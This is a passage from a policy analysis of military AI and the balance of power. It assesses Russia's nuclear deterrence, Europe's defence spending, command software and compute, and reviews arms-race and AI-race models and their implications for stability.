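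China spends 35 percent as much on its armed forces as the United States. Treated as a bloc, China and Russia spend 56 percent as much, which is above the 40 percent threshold for a second pole. But a fair comparison also has to include America's allies. Adding just Germany, Britain, France and Japan to the American total lowers the figure to 42 percent, and adding a few more allies would push it below 40. Russia adds almost nothing to China's share of compute.

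### A regional disrupter

In military AI alone, Russia is most accurately described as a regional disrupter. European armies, and any American force that might fight beside them, have to prepare for Russian drones that jamming cannot stop. China has no comparable need to plan around Russian autonomous weapons. Russia also spreads its weapons and methods, for example to Iran. But it trails others in general-purpose AI models and chips, and Ukraine, like Russia, is testing drones that choose their own targets.

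This placement would be wrong if Russia trained a competitive model on its own hardware, or if its autonomous weapons forced China as well as Western countries to change their plans. The "regional" label applies only to AI. Russia is more than a regional power overall because its nuclear weapons could destroy any other country.

### A third pole because of nuclear weapons

At the start of 2025 Russia had roughly 4,300 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, somewhat more than the United States and about seven times as many as China. A state that led in AI would risk losing its own cities if it tried to force Russia to surrender territory or change its government. Better targeting software does not remove that risk, so Russia can refuse such demands even if it is far behind in AI.

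However, Russia's nuclear arsenal protects it only from some kinds of pressure. It did not stop Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, from bombing Sber's and Yandex's data centres, or the United States from cutting off Russia's supply of advanced chips. Some theorists would also say that one great strength is not enough. Randall Schweller, a political scientist quoted by the Stimson Center, requires "a complete portfolio of power capabilities". Russia's military budget is only a fifth of America's, and its compute is negligible.

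Russia is still a pole in the general balance of power because it controls its own arsenal, which both Washington and Beijing have to take into account. They would have to do so even if Russia had no AI, so the arsenal does not make Russia a pole in military AI.

### Could AI cancel the arsenal?

Nuclear deterrence depends on how many warheads would reach their targets after an enemy had struck first:

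warheads that arrive = W × s × c × (1 − d)

W is the number of warheads ready for launch, s the share that survives the strike, c the share of survivors whose crews receive the order to fire, and d the share of launched warheads that defences intercept. Suppose Russia has 1,500 warheads ready, and an attacker destroys 95 percent of them, blocks orders to half of the rest and intercepts half of those launched. About 19 would still arrive, enough to destroy several large cities. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why an attacker would need near-perfect results and would have to be sure of them in advance.

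Missile submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy because they are hard to find. If an attacker finds each one with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n submarines stays hidden is 1 − qⁿ. With four at sea and q at 90 percent, that chance is 34 percent. But a breakthrough in sensors might reveal all four at once. If they were always found or missed together, the chance would be only 10 percent. Russia also has missiles on trucks, which an attacker would have to find at the same time.

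*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, presents a thought experiment in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and the submarines that navies are building now would still be in service. The example concerns American submarines, but the reasoning also applies to Russian ones. None of the national security experts interviewed for the paper was confident of predicting AI's effects. Even with faster research, a working network would take time, because someone would have to build the sensors and place them across an ocean.

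There is no public evidence that any country can now locate all of Russia's missile submarines at once. This offers limited reassurance, because a country with that ability would keep it secret.

The other possibility is that an attacker could disable Russia's command system. Anthropic's Mythos succeeded in a test on classified American systems, which suggests that even well-guarded networks may be vulnerable to AI. But that test did not show that a model could break into an isolated Russian network from outside, or keep it disabled during a war. The Soviet Union also built a backup called Perimeter to send launch orders if its leaders were dead, and Russia is believed to have kept it. An attacker could not rehearse against the real system without risking discovery.

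On current evidence, AI has not removed the protection Russia gets from its nuclear weapons. If progress in sensors or cyber attack sped up sharply, Russia would need countermeasures just as quickly, and its shortage of compute would put it at a disadvantage in developing them.

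## What leaving out Europe does to the picture

Russia has a huge nuclear arsenal but hardly any compute. No single government controls Europe's resources, but Europe has far more compute than Russia and several serious AI companies. By SIPRI's figures, NATO's European members spent $559 billion on their armed forces in 2025, nearly three times as much as Russia. Segal and Kahl nonetheless both describe AI as a system with two poles, neither of them European.

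The countries counted as Europe vary between statistics. The $559 billion includes Britain and Norway but not Turkey, which spent another $30 billion. Compute figures often cover only the EU, which excludes Britain and Norway. Ukraine belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, and SIPRI counts it separately.

Accounts that do include Europe often treat it as a regulator. Orlowski, at the National University of Singapore, describes the EU as the supposed third member of a "Big Three" and says it expects to shape AI through rules, standards and the size of its market. These tools have little direct effect on armies. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and its AI Office has no mandate for defence or national security, as Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) write in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations.

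### What Europe buys and builds

European rearmament is recent and fast. European allies and Canada raised their core defence spending by nearly 20 percent in 2025, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026). Tu.no's *Rapport* (2026), a Norwegian news report on NATO's estimates, gives a further rise of 11 percent in 2026, to $634 billion, compared with $850 billion for the United States. News.at's *Fünf NATO-Mitgliedstaaten erreichen 2026 Fünf-Prozent-Ziel* (2026) gives $777 billion for the same group. The two totals appear to use different price bases, so only the $634 billion is comparable with the American figure.

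Germany contributed more to the 2025 increase than any other European ally. It spent $114 billion on its military that year, 24 percent more than in 2024. It no longer counts military spending above 1 percent of GDP towards its legal limit on borrowing, and it has pledged to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on its military by 2029. Based on its 2025 GDP, that would be about $173 billion, close to Russia's current $190 billion.

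Most of this money pays for soldiers, ships, aircraft and ammunition, and joint European funding for new military technology is small. In April 2026 the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for shared military research, awarded €1.07 billion to 57 projects, according to the law firm CMS. The awards averaged about €19 million and covered many technologies besides AI. One project the fund supports is developing an AI-driven swarm of ten drones. The Pentagon's request for its Drone Dominance initiative is roughly 40 times the total awarded.

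National orders are bigger. In May 2026 Germany and Ukraine launched "Brave Germany", a programme that includes about 5,000 AI-enabled medium-range strike drones (Desmarais 2026, *Europe's AI defence revolution*). Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, announced in 2025 that it would build 6,000 of its HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine. The HX-2 carries software that can find its target again after jamming. Ukraine claims its factories could build 5,000 small drones in less than five hours, though most of those are much cheaper and have a shorter range.

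Britain's 2025 defence review promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", a network meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. France's armed forces ministry has an agreement to use general models from Mistral. Analysts who spoke to Desmarais named Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine as the European countries that have done most to bring AI into their forces.

*The Neo-Prime Time* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, calls companies such as Helsing "neo-primes", meaning new firms that take on work once reserved for the large traditional arms makers. They mostly write applications, such as software that analyses sensor data. A European government can therefore buy targeting software from a European company and still depend on an American model or cloud to run it.

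### Command software

European armies have many command systems, which often cannot exchange data. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, traces part of the problem to Link 16, NATO's standard for sharing battlefield data. A radar receives echoes, its own computer decides which come from real aircraft, and Link 16 passes on only those targets. Link 16's designers chose this method because 1990s computers could not have handled the raw data.

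The method discards useful information. Suppose each of three radars shows a false echo at a given spot one time in ten because of noise. If the noise is independent, all three show a false echo there only one time in a thousand. Three faint echoes together are therefore good evidence of an aircraft, but under Link 16 each radar may discard its own echo as clutter. Ukraine's Delta combines raw data from many kinds of sensor, which is one reason ECFR considers it ahead of anything in the EU.

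NATO bought Maven, an American command software system, in March 2025. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, has said that Europe has no viable alternative, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. Vandier helped to adopt the system, so he has a reason to defend the choice, but as a French officer he has no national reason to favour an American supplier.

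Several governments want to replace American software anyway. The Dutch state secretary for defence has called for a fully working alternative to Palantir, which makes Maven, and a British parliamentary report described such dependence as an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to ICDS. The table draws partly on *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in November 2026.

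| Country | Planned system | Supplier | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Arcadia, an AI-enabled military platform | Several companies | Version for field use by mid-2027 |
| Germany | Platform for combining military data | Shortlist without Palantir | Deployment from 2027 |
| Netherlands | Replacement for Palantir software | Probably Dutch and other European companies | Within two years |
| Britain | Digital targeting web | Several companies | 2027 |

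A person familiar with the German plans told Reuters that none of the shortlisted systems matches Palantir's, but that they should meet about 80 percent of the army's needs within a year. The importance of the shortfall depends on which needs remain unmet. Helsing says it could deliver an early version of its new intelligence software, Clarity, to the German brigade in Lithuania within months, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026). That brigade would probably be among the first German units to fight in a war with Russia.

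Separate national systems reduce dependence on the United States but could make it harder for European armies to fight together. The Dutch procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge about AI and decision-making but that it is "very fragmented". ECFR proposes a shared architecture under a multinational authority, with code that every participating government can inspect. It warns against simply adopting a new American standard for operating drones. The US government presents that software as open-source, but developers at two European manufacturers told ECFR that they could not see substantial parts of the code. Those manufacturers compete with American ones, so they have a commercial motive to complain, but their governments could easily check the claim.

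American control can extend to weapons that Europeans build themselves. Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles but at first could not let Ukraine fire them into Russia. The mission-planning software and data fell under American arms export rules, so Washington had to approve such strikes.

ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) found in November that adoption is also uneven across Europe. It argues that European allies need to be able to use military AI without the United States, especially advanced models that can coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. European governments had assumed that American weapons would follow shared principles of responsible use. The second Trump administration has since put speed first, so American systems may no longer reflect the rules of the European armies that use them.

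Replacing the software would not end Europe's deeper dependence on the American military. IISS's *A European Way of War Without the United States* (2026) describes how European forces let capabilities such as intelligence, surveillance, and air and missile defence decline because they expected Americans to fill the gaps. A French or German version of Maven would be much less useful if the satellites and aircraft that supply its data belonged to a country that had left the war.

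### Compute and models

Negele and colleagues put the EU's share of the world's AI computing performance at nearly 5 percent, close to Späth's figure, but caution that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputers. In Epoch AI's broader estimates from October 2026, all countries other than the two leaders together hold 18 percent. That includes the Gulf states, Japan and many others, so Europe's share must be well below 18 percent, and 5 percent is still a reasonable working figure.

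Europe plans to build more computing capacity. Negele and colleagues cite €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centres. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the plan had grown to seven sites and about €30 billion. The larger sum is less than a tenth of what the largest American technology companies invested in 2025 alone. Negele and colleagues expect the gap to stay the same or widen.

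Europe's small share is less of an obstacle to training a good model than it seems. Five percent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026 is 750,000. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that speed. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the time needed would be

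6.6 × 10²⁵ / (750,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 220,000 seconds

or about two and a half days. In practice, nobody could use these chips as one machine. They sit in many places, many belong to American cloud companies, and most already have other work. Developers also need a great deal of compute for the experiments that come before the final run, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. But a twentieth of the chips, gathered in one place, could do the same job in about 50 days. Europe's difficulty therefore has as much to do with concentrating money and chips in one project as with the total number of chips.

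Negele and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that European models trailed the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months. They based this on Magistral Medium, then Mistral's most advanced model, which scored 75 percent on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. China's DeepSeek V3.1 scored 85 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 88, so Mistral's model made about 1.7 times as many mistakes as DeepSeek's and twice as many as Anthropic's. It also cost more to use than DeepSeek's.

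The newer evidence is indirect and does not suggest that Europe is catching up. Europe's count of notable models fell from three in 2024 to two in 2025. If the lag is still 6 to 12 months, it amounts to 7 to 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the frontier's recent pace. Money is also a problem. Negele and colleagues give Mistral's projected revenue for 2025 as $60 million, while OpenAI was already earning at an annual rate of $10 billion that June.

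The best open-weight models are Chinese and have trailed the frontier by only a few months, so a European army could get closer to the frontier by downloading one than by buying a European model. However, it would have to worry about hidden flaws.

The lag matters most for general models and the staff work that depends on them, and much less for the small models that run on drones such as the HX-2. Europe is weak in autonomous weapons mainly because its armies have ordered thousands of them while Ukraine builds millions.

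### Three ways to count Europe

Analysts can count European countries separately, treat them as one actor, or include them in an American bloc. The table applies each treatment to SIPRI's spending data for 2025. N, the effective number of powers, is one divided by the sum of squared shares.

| Treatment | Three largest spenders | N | Poles at 40% of the leader | Actors needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
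| European states separate | US $954bn, China $336bn, Russia $190bn | 7.4 | 1: US | 3 |
| European NATO as one actor | US $954bn, Europe $559bn, China $336bn | 5.9 | 2: US and Europe | 2 |
| All of NATO as one bloc | NATO $1,581bn, China $336bn, Russia $190bn | 3.1 | 1: NATO | 1 |

Treating Europe as one actor puts a third large power next to the United States and China, yet N falls from 7.4 to 5.9. This follows from the formula. If two states with shares a and b merge, their contribution to the sum of squares changes from a² + b² to

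(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The sum grows by 2ab, so N must fall. Merging replaces many small and medium-sized spenders with one large one, which counts as greater concentration. An analyst who looked only at N would conclude that a united Europe made the world less multipolar, even though the United States would face one more large, independent power.

The 40 percent threshold also has the odd result that Europe counts as a pole in the second row and China does not, because SIPRI's estimate for China is only 35 percent of the American total. Doubling China's figure to allow for lower prices there would give three poles if Europe is treated as one actor and two under either of the other treatments.

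Europe's place above the threshold is fairly secure. Even without Britain, NATO's European members spend 49 percent as much as the United States. But American spending was unusually low in 2025. SIPRI's Nan Tian, quoted in StratPost's *SIPRI*, said that Congress had approved more than $1 trillion for 2026 and that the total could reach $1.5 trillion in 2027. Europe's 2025 budget would be only 37 percent of $1.5 trillion. The $777 billion that Europe and Canada are expected to spend in 2026 would be 52 percent.

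How Europe is counted hardly matters for compute. The whole EU has about 7 percent as much compute as the United States, far below any plausible threshold for a pole. Adding the EU's 5 percent share to the American 75 percent lowers N only from 1.7 to 1.5, and there is one pole in either case.

### Who decides in Europe

A bloc is a pole only if its members act together, and European governments make their own decisions about buying weapons and going to war. France and Britain each control their own nuclear weapons, and France and Germany are developing separate command platforms.

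The EU does act as one on trade, and it has agreed to lend its members up to €150 billion for arms purchases, most of them joint. But its foreign and defence policy usually requires unanimity among 27 governments. Suppose that each government has a 95 percent chance of supporting a proposal and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them support it is then

0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25

Five governments would agree 77 percent of the time under the same assumption. Real governments bargain and pressure one another, so the 25 percent figure is probably too low, but the example helps explain why European military cooperation often starts with a small group of willing states.

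The case for counting Europe within an American bloc rests on NATO. The alliance's top military commander is an American general, its headquarters use Maven, and most European armies have planned for decades to fight alongside American forces. Counting Europe this way is most realistic for a war against Russia in which the United States took part.

The alliance has become less predictable, though. ECFR lists American tariffs on Europe, threats to annex Greenland and the suspension of intelligence for Ukraine in March 2025 as reasons for doubt. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models gave European governments another reason. It is also uncertain whether European governments would join an American war against China. NATO and the EU also have different priorities. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* describes NATO as concerned mainly with making allied systems work together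 and the EU with technological sovereignty, and warns that the two efforts may become incompatible.

For military AI today, European states are most accurately counted separately, with a record of which of their systems would stop working without American help. Treating Europe as one actor is a prediction about its future. It would become accurate if a European force could fight for several months under a joint command, using its own intelligence and software, after Washington had withdrawn American intelligence and software.

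### The argument over "Europe 2031"

In June 2026, a group of European AI researchers and investors published *Europe 2031*, a scenario of nearly 20,000 words. It brings Europe back into the analysis and concludes that Europe is on course to become powerless. The story follows a European Commission official and a European start-up founder in Silicon Valley.

In 2027 a free model that is very good at hacking sets off a wave of ransomware attacks. Organisations that have switched to weaker European AI suffer most, because their defences are out of date. The United States and China then ban open frontier models, which leaves Europe dependent on closed American ones. In 2029 computing power runs short, and the United States rations it by country, halving what most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. The EU cannot find enough votes to retaliate. In 2031 the United States demands control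 of ASML, and Europe has to choose between American protection, China and isolation.

The world in the Europe 2031 scenario resembles Kahl's asymmetric bipolarity. The United States leads in cognitive AI and China dominates physical AI, such as robots, according to *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, a news report on the scenario. An analysis can therefore include Europe without finding a multipolar structure.

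Two days after the scenario's release, Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, a step the scenario had not predicted until 2029 (Schaefer 2026, *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*). This strengthens the claim that access to American AI is insecure. It is weaker evidence for the economic collapse in the later chapters, because access returned less than three weeks later and users had other models in the meantime. The scenario's estimate of 5 percent for Europe's compute does not independently confirm Negele and colleagues' figure, because Daan Juijn worked on both.

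The paper proposes that Europe make itself indispensable through a coalition of middle powers, more investment in robotics and a very large expansion of computing capacity on European soil, in partnership with American companies. According to the technology researcher Frederike Kaltheuner, the paper's target of 15 percent of world AI compute by 2031 means raising Europe's capacity from about 2 gigawatts to 55. Capacity would have to almost double every year for five years. Running continuously, the data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024.

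Kaltheuner objects that the new data centres would mostly run American models on American-controlled clouds, and Europe would get a promise of access in return. In the scenario itself, Washington halves Europe's compute as soon as supplies run short, so it would keep such a promise only while doing so required little sacrifice. Juijn answers that few European companies can build on this scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American data centres on its territory. That would give Europe some leverage, but European customers would probably be the first to lose service. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that such partnerships would create "a false sense of security". Meyers would rather see Europe build on its strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models.

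The scenario also assumes that the best models will keep a large and lasting lead over all others. Kaltheuner points out that the gap had shrunk from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months, and that a ban on open models would deprive China of one of its best means of competing. von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 Gets Wrong*, adds that the scenario implies that every European attempt at independence will fail. The gap between American and Chinese models widened in late 2026, which gives the assumption of a lasting lead some support, but this trend has lasted only a few months.

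A more basic objection is that the scenario treats AI as a race to build the best model, which ignores Europe's other assets. The EU is a very large market, and AI companies need paying customers to cover their enormous costs. The EU also has industrial data and factories that the leaders want. It gets on better with both the United States and China than they do with each other, so it might be able to buy from both or mediate between them. Many countries manage without making a critical technology themselves because they have something else to trade.

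The scenario partly accounts for these assets, since it recommends using supply-chain positions as joint leverage and suggests that a coalition could mediate. The likely defence of the scenario is that leverage is useless if governments cannot agree to use it. In the story, the vote on retaliation fails, and other member states give the Dutch government little support when Washington presses it to cut ASML's exports to China. Europe's reliance on American protection against Russia also limits how far it can play the two leaders against each other.

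The critics have the stronger case on civilian AI as long as open models stay close to the frontier, because Europe can then use its market and industry without having to give anything up for American access. The paper's case becomes stronger if frontier models pull well ahead of open ones. In military AI, market size matters less. Refusing to buy American software may win better terms over several years, but it would not restore a command system that stopped working during a Russian attack.

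### When Europe changes the answer

An analyst can safely omit an actor if nothing it might plausibly do would change the conclusion. An analyst forecasting who will train the most capable model next year can leave out Europe, because even if it doubled its share of compute to 10 percent, it would have about a seventh of the American total. Leaving Europe out also does little harm to an analysis of the first weeks of a war over Taiwan, because the forces and software already in the region would matter most.

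Leaving Europe out of an analysis of a war with Russia would be a serious mistake. European NATO members outspend Russia by almost three to one, and Germany's new drones and command software are meant for such a war. The outcome might depend on whether those systems worked without American help, and analysts cannot examine that with a two-country model.

Europe can also affect the balance between the United States and China without threatening China. If European armies could hold off Russia on their own, Washington could move aircraft, interceptors and intelligence staff to the Pacific. If they could not, Washington would have to keep some of these forces in Europe or accept the risk of a Russian attack. An agreement on autonomous weapons that covered only the United States and China would have a similar gap, because German, French, British and Ukrainian companies could go on making and selling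 them.

The planned replacements for Palantir will be an early test of whether forecasts that reach into the 2030s should treat Europe as a possible third pole in military AI. France and Germany both expect to have systems in use in 2027. The case for a third pole will be much stronger if the two systems can exchange raw sensor data and operate throughout a large exercise without American software. If the deadlines slip, or each system works only with its own country's weapons, analysts will have good reason to keep counting Europe as separate states that depend on the United States.

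## How the number of competitors affects arms races and war

If European governments built a third pole in military AI, scholars would disagree about whether it made war more likely. This debate about great powers in general began in the 1960s. Kenneth Waltz argued that two great powers are safer than many. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964).

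### Clear threats or divided attention

In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz argued that when there are two great powers, each knows who threatens it and cannot rely on another state to deal with the threat. When there are five, each can hope that another will act, and an aggressor can hope that its opponents will fail to unite, as Waltz thought German leaders had hoped before both world wars.

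Alliances also work differently when there are several major powers than when there are two. In 1914 Germany could not let Austria-Hungary collapse, because Germany would then have stood alone in the middle of Europe, so the weaker partner could drag the stronger one into war. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and expected American support. The United States forced them to stop, and it could do this because its own security hardly depended on them.

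Waltz conceded that two rivals tend to overreact, since each easily sees the other's loss as its own gain. He judged miscalculation to be worse, because overreaction leads at most to some unnecessary weapons and perhaps limited wars. But the limited wars of the Cold War killed millions of people in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere.

Deutsch and Singer started from the number of relationships. Among n states there are

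n(n − 1)/2

pairs, which is one pair for two states, three for three and ten for five. More pairs could mean more quarrels, but they also give each state more potential mediators, and an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another. Each state also has to divide its attention. With n − 1 rivals, it can give each of them an average share of only 1/(n − 1), or 25 percent in a world of five. If a conflict needs more attention than that to escalate, it will tend to fade. Deutsch and Singer expected even many-sided systems to break down eventually, only more slowly than a world split into two tight camps.

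Waltz agreed that having more rivals divides a government's attention but drew the opposite conclusion, that a government watching four rivals is more likely to misjudge one of them.

One part of Waltz's case applies poorly to the United States and China. He thought the Cold War superpowers had fewer disputes because they hardly traded with each other. The United States and China trade a great deal, and they have already used their control of chips and rare earths, respectively, against each other.

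### What past wars can settle

In *Bipolarity and War*, Frank Wayman (1984) tested both views against wars among major powers from 1815 to 1965. He distinguished bipolar power, in which two states hold most of the capabilities, from bipolar alliances, in which states form two hostile camps. The earlier debate had conflated the two, but they were almost unrelated over the period, with a correlation of 0.01.

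Wayman counted power as bipolar when the top two states held more than half of all major-power capabilities. About three-quarters of the wars that began in such years were small. In multipolar years, when power was more evenly spread, about three-quarters were large, including both world wars. But wars were not more frequent in multipolar years, which made up 34 percent of the period and produced 27 percent of the wars. These results support Waltz on the size of wars but not on their number.

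The results for alliances partly support Deutsch and Singer. In the twentieth century, looser alliances tended to come before less war. In the nineteenth century, they tended to come before more war, perhaps because states that expected a war left their alliances to stay uncommitted. The twentieth-century results suggest that the safest combination is two dominant powers with loose alliances.

A Stimson Center review instead concluded that multipolar periods have more wars, but that these are more often civil wars and small conflicts. The two findings cover partly different sets of wars, since Wayman left out civil wars and wars between minor states. Both rest on very few great-power wars. The Cold War is the main example of peace between two poles, but it was also the first great-power rivalry in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center therefore treats those weapons as a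 confounding variable, because the data cannot separate their effect from that of bipolarity. Waltz himself wrote in 1993 that nuclear weapons restore much of the simplicity that a multipolar world loses.

There is even less evidence about systems with exactly three powers. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) argues that such a system probably behaves differently from one with five or six, and that scholars have neglected it because modern history has no example. With three powers, any two can combine against the third. This danger does not exist with two powers, and a victim can escape it more easily with six.

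### Richardson's arms race

A mathematical model can at least show what the two sides disagree about. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War, wrote equations for how states respond to one another's military spending. For a state that spends x, the yearly change is

dx/dt = k × (total spending of its rivals) − a × x + g

Here k is the strength of its reaction to each rival, a is the restraint that comes from the cost of what it already spends, and g covers other motives, such as an old grievance. If n identical states all spend x, each faces rivals who spend (n − 1)x in total, so

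dx/dt = [(n − 1)k − a] × x + g

Spending settles at a steady level only if the expression in square brackets is negative, so a must be greater than (n − 1)k. Martins (2021), in *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model*, derives the same condition for identical states that start from different levels of spending. However strong the restraint, spending will grow without limit if there are enough competitors.

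Suppose that k is 0.3, a is 0.5 and g is 10. With two states, each settles at 10/(0.5 − 0.3) = 50 units of spending. With three states, 2k − a is +0.1, so spending never settles and eventually doubles about every seven years.

Deutsch and Singer's point about attention changes the result. If a state divides a fixed amount of concern equally among its n − 1 rivals, its reaction to each one is k/(n − 1). The n − 1 then cancels out, and the race settles at 50 for any number of states.

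| States | Pairs | Attention per rival | Spending if k stays at 0.3 per rival | Spending if rivals share k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | Settles at 50 | Settles at 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | Grows without limit | Settles at 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | Grows without limit, and faster | Settles at 50 |

The dispute therefore depends on whether a state adds up the threats it faces or divides its effort among them, and military AI includes examples of both. Developers can often adapt software that recognises one enemy's drones to recognise another's at little extra cost, so a second rival need not double the spending. Interceptors and trained crews can be in only one place at a time, so a state has to add up the threats when deciding how many it needs.

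Real states also differ greatly, and many pairs ignore each other. *Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race* (Dresselhaus, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, finds that a third state can always join a stable two-state race in some way that keeps it stable. With the numbers above, the three-state race still settles if the newcomer and the other two react to each other with a strength below about 0.22 instead of 0.3. The number of pairs that react strongly is therefore a better guide to stability than the number of states. Russia adds less to a Chinese-American race in autonomous weapons than a simple count of states would imply, because China has little reason to respond to Russian drones.

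Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". The equations also predict arms spending rather than war, and a costly arms race can end without war.

### Racing to build the most powerful AI

Richardson's model has no finish line, but another group of models assumes that the first to build an extremely powerful AI wins a prize, and that haste can cause a disaster for everyone. The best-known is *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it is unsafe, every team gets nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) stresses when it restates the model. If it is safe, the winner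 gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

When all teams know one another's skill, the best team chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. If it chose more safety than this, the second team could overtake it by cutting corners and would gain by doing so. With more teams, the gap between the best and the second-best tends to be smaller, so the winner takes less care.

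The table gives the risk of disaster when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1). A large μ means differences in skill matter much more than willingness to take risks.

| Importance of skill | What each team knows | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 3 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (μ = 1) | Everyone's skill | 67% | 75% |
| Low (μ = 1) | Only its own skill | 67% | 75% |
| High (μ = 10) | Everyone's skill | 10% | 14% |
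| High (μ = 10) | Only its own skill | 1.3% | 0.7% |

An extra team raises the risk in three of the four rows and lowers it in the last. In that row, only teams with little skill cut corners, and such a team is less likely to win against two opponents than against one. The high-skill rows also illustrate that the risk is greater when teams know more about each other, a result the paper calls surprising. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Governments that publish their progress to build trust could therefore speed up a close race, unless they also agree on limits.

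*To regulate or not* (2019) finds that a race becomes more dangerous with more teams because at least one is more likely to be careless. In its model, a careless team wins the race if the others are careful. If each team has a 10 percent chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 19 percent with two teams, 27 percent with three and 65 percent with ten.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (autumn 2026) models why competitors hurry, using three companies that compete for a prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In every case it reports, removing the contest for the prize closes most of the gap between the speed the companies choose when racing and the speed they would choose together. Its baseline, an 18-month burst of progress with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, comes from a scenario and is not an estimate. The same scenario assumes that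 the risk falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. No authority could impose such a cap on the United States and China.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. If the risk of disaster is high enough, pausing together is stable but racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Racing remains a possible outcome even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

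These models assume a race for a final prize, which fits general AI much better than weapons. Ukraine and Russia keep copying and countering each other's drones, and neither wins such a prize. Kahl argues that even the contest between the United States and China has no single finish line, and without one, the pressure to cut corners would be weaker.

### Two states that can race or pause

Most models that apply this reasoning to governments have two players. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Root (2026) models the United States and China as each choosing whether to cooperate or to sabotage the other on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. Both economies would grow fastest if both cooperated. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better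 by choosing sabotage no matter what the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation arise only when the model includes shared dangers, such as loss of control over AI or its spread to others.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would rather pause if the others pause, and races only because it fears that they will not. Inspections can work in a trust dilemma because proof that the other side has stopped is a reason to stop as well, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it is a reason to speed up.

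Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that either can be right, depending on how much states fear a catastrophe. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of one. A simplified version of their game also shows where the number of states matters. Suppose that n equally capable states compete, that winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and that a catastrophe costs every state C. Suppose also that a state that races while all the others pause is certain to get there first. If all of them pause, each has a 1/n chance of winning safely later. A state gains by breaking the pause when

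0.85 − 0.15 × C > 1/n

With two states, the temptation to cheat on a pause disappears once a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. This threshold rises to 3.4 with three states and 5 with ten. A pause is harder to keep among many states because each has a smaller chance of winning if everyone waits, and so gives up less by cheating.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the world is multipolar but defend using two players because computing power and talent are so concentrated. That is reasonable for now, since a country that cannot train a frontier model gains little by breaking a pause. It would become less reasonable during a long pause, because if the two leaders stopped and others continued, states that the game leaves out could close a gap of a year or so in models and become players. The model includes a two-player form of this problem, called "Subversion,"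 in which the leader pauses out of caution and the state behind it races to catch up.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is the bad outcome in Root's game, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other.

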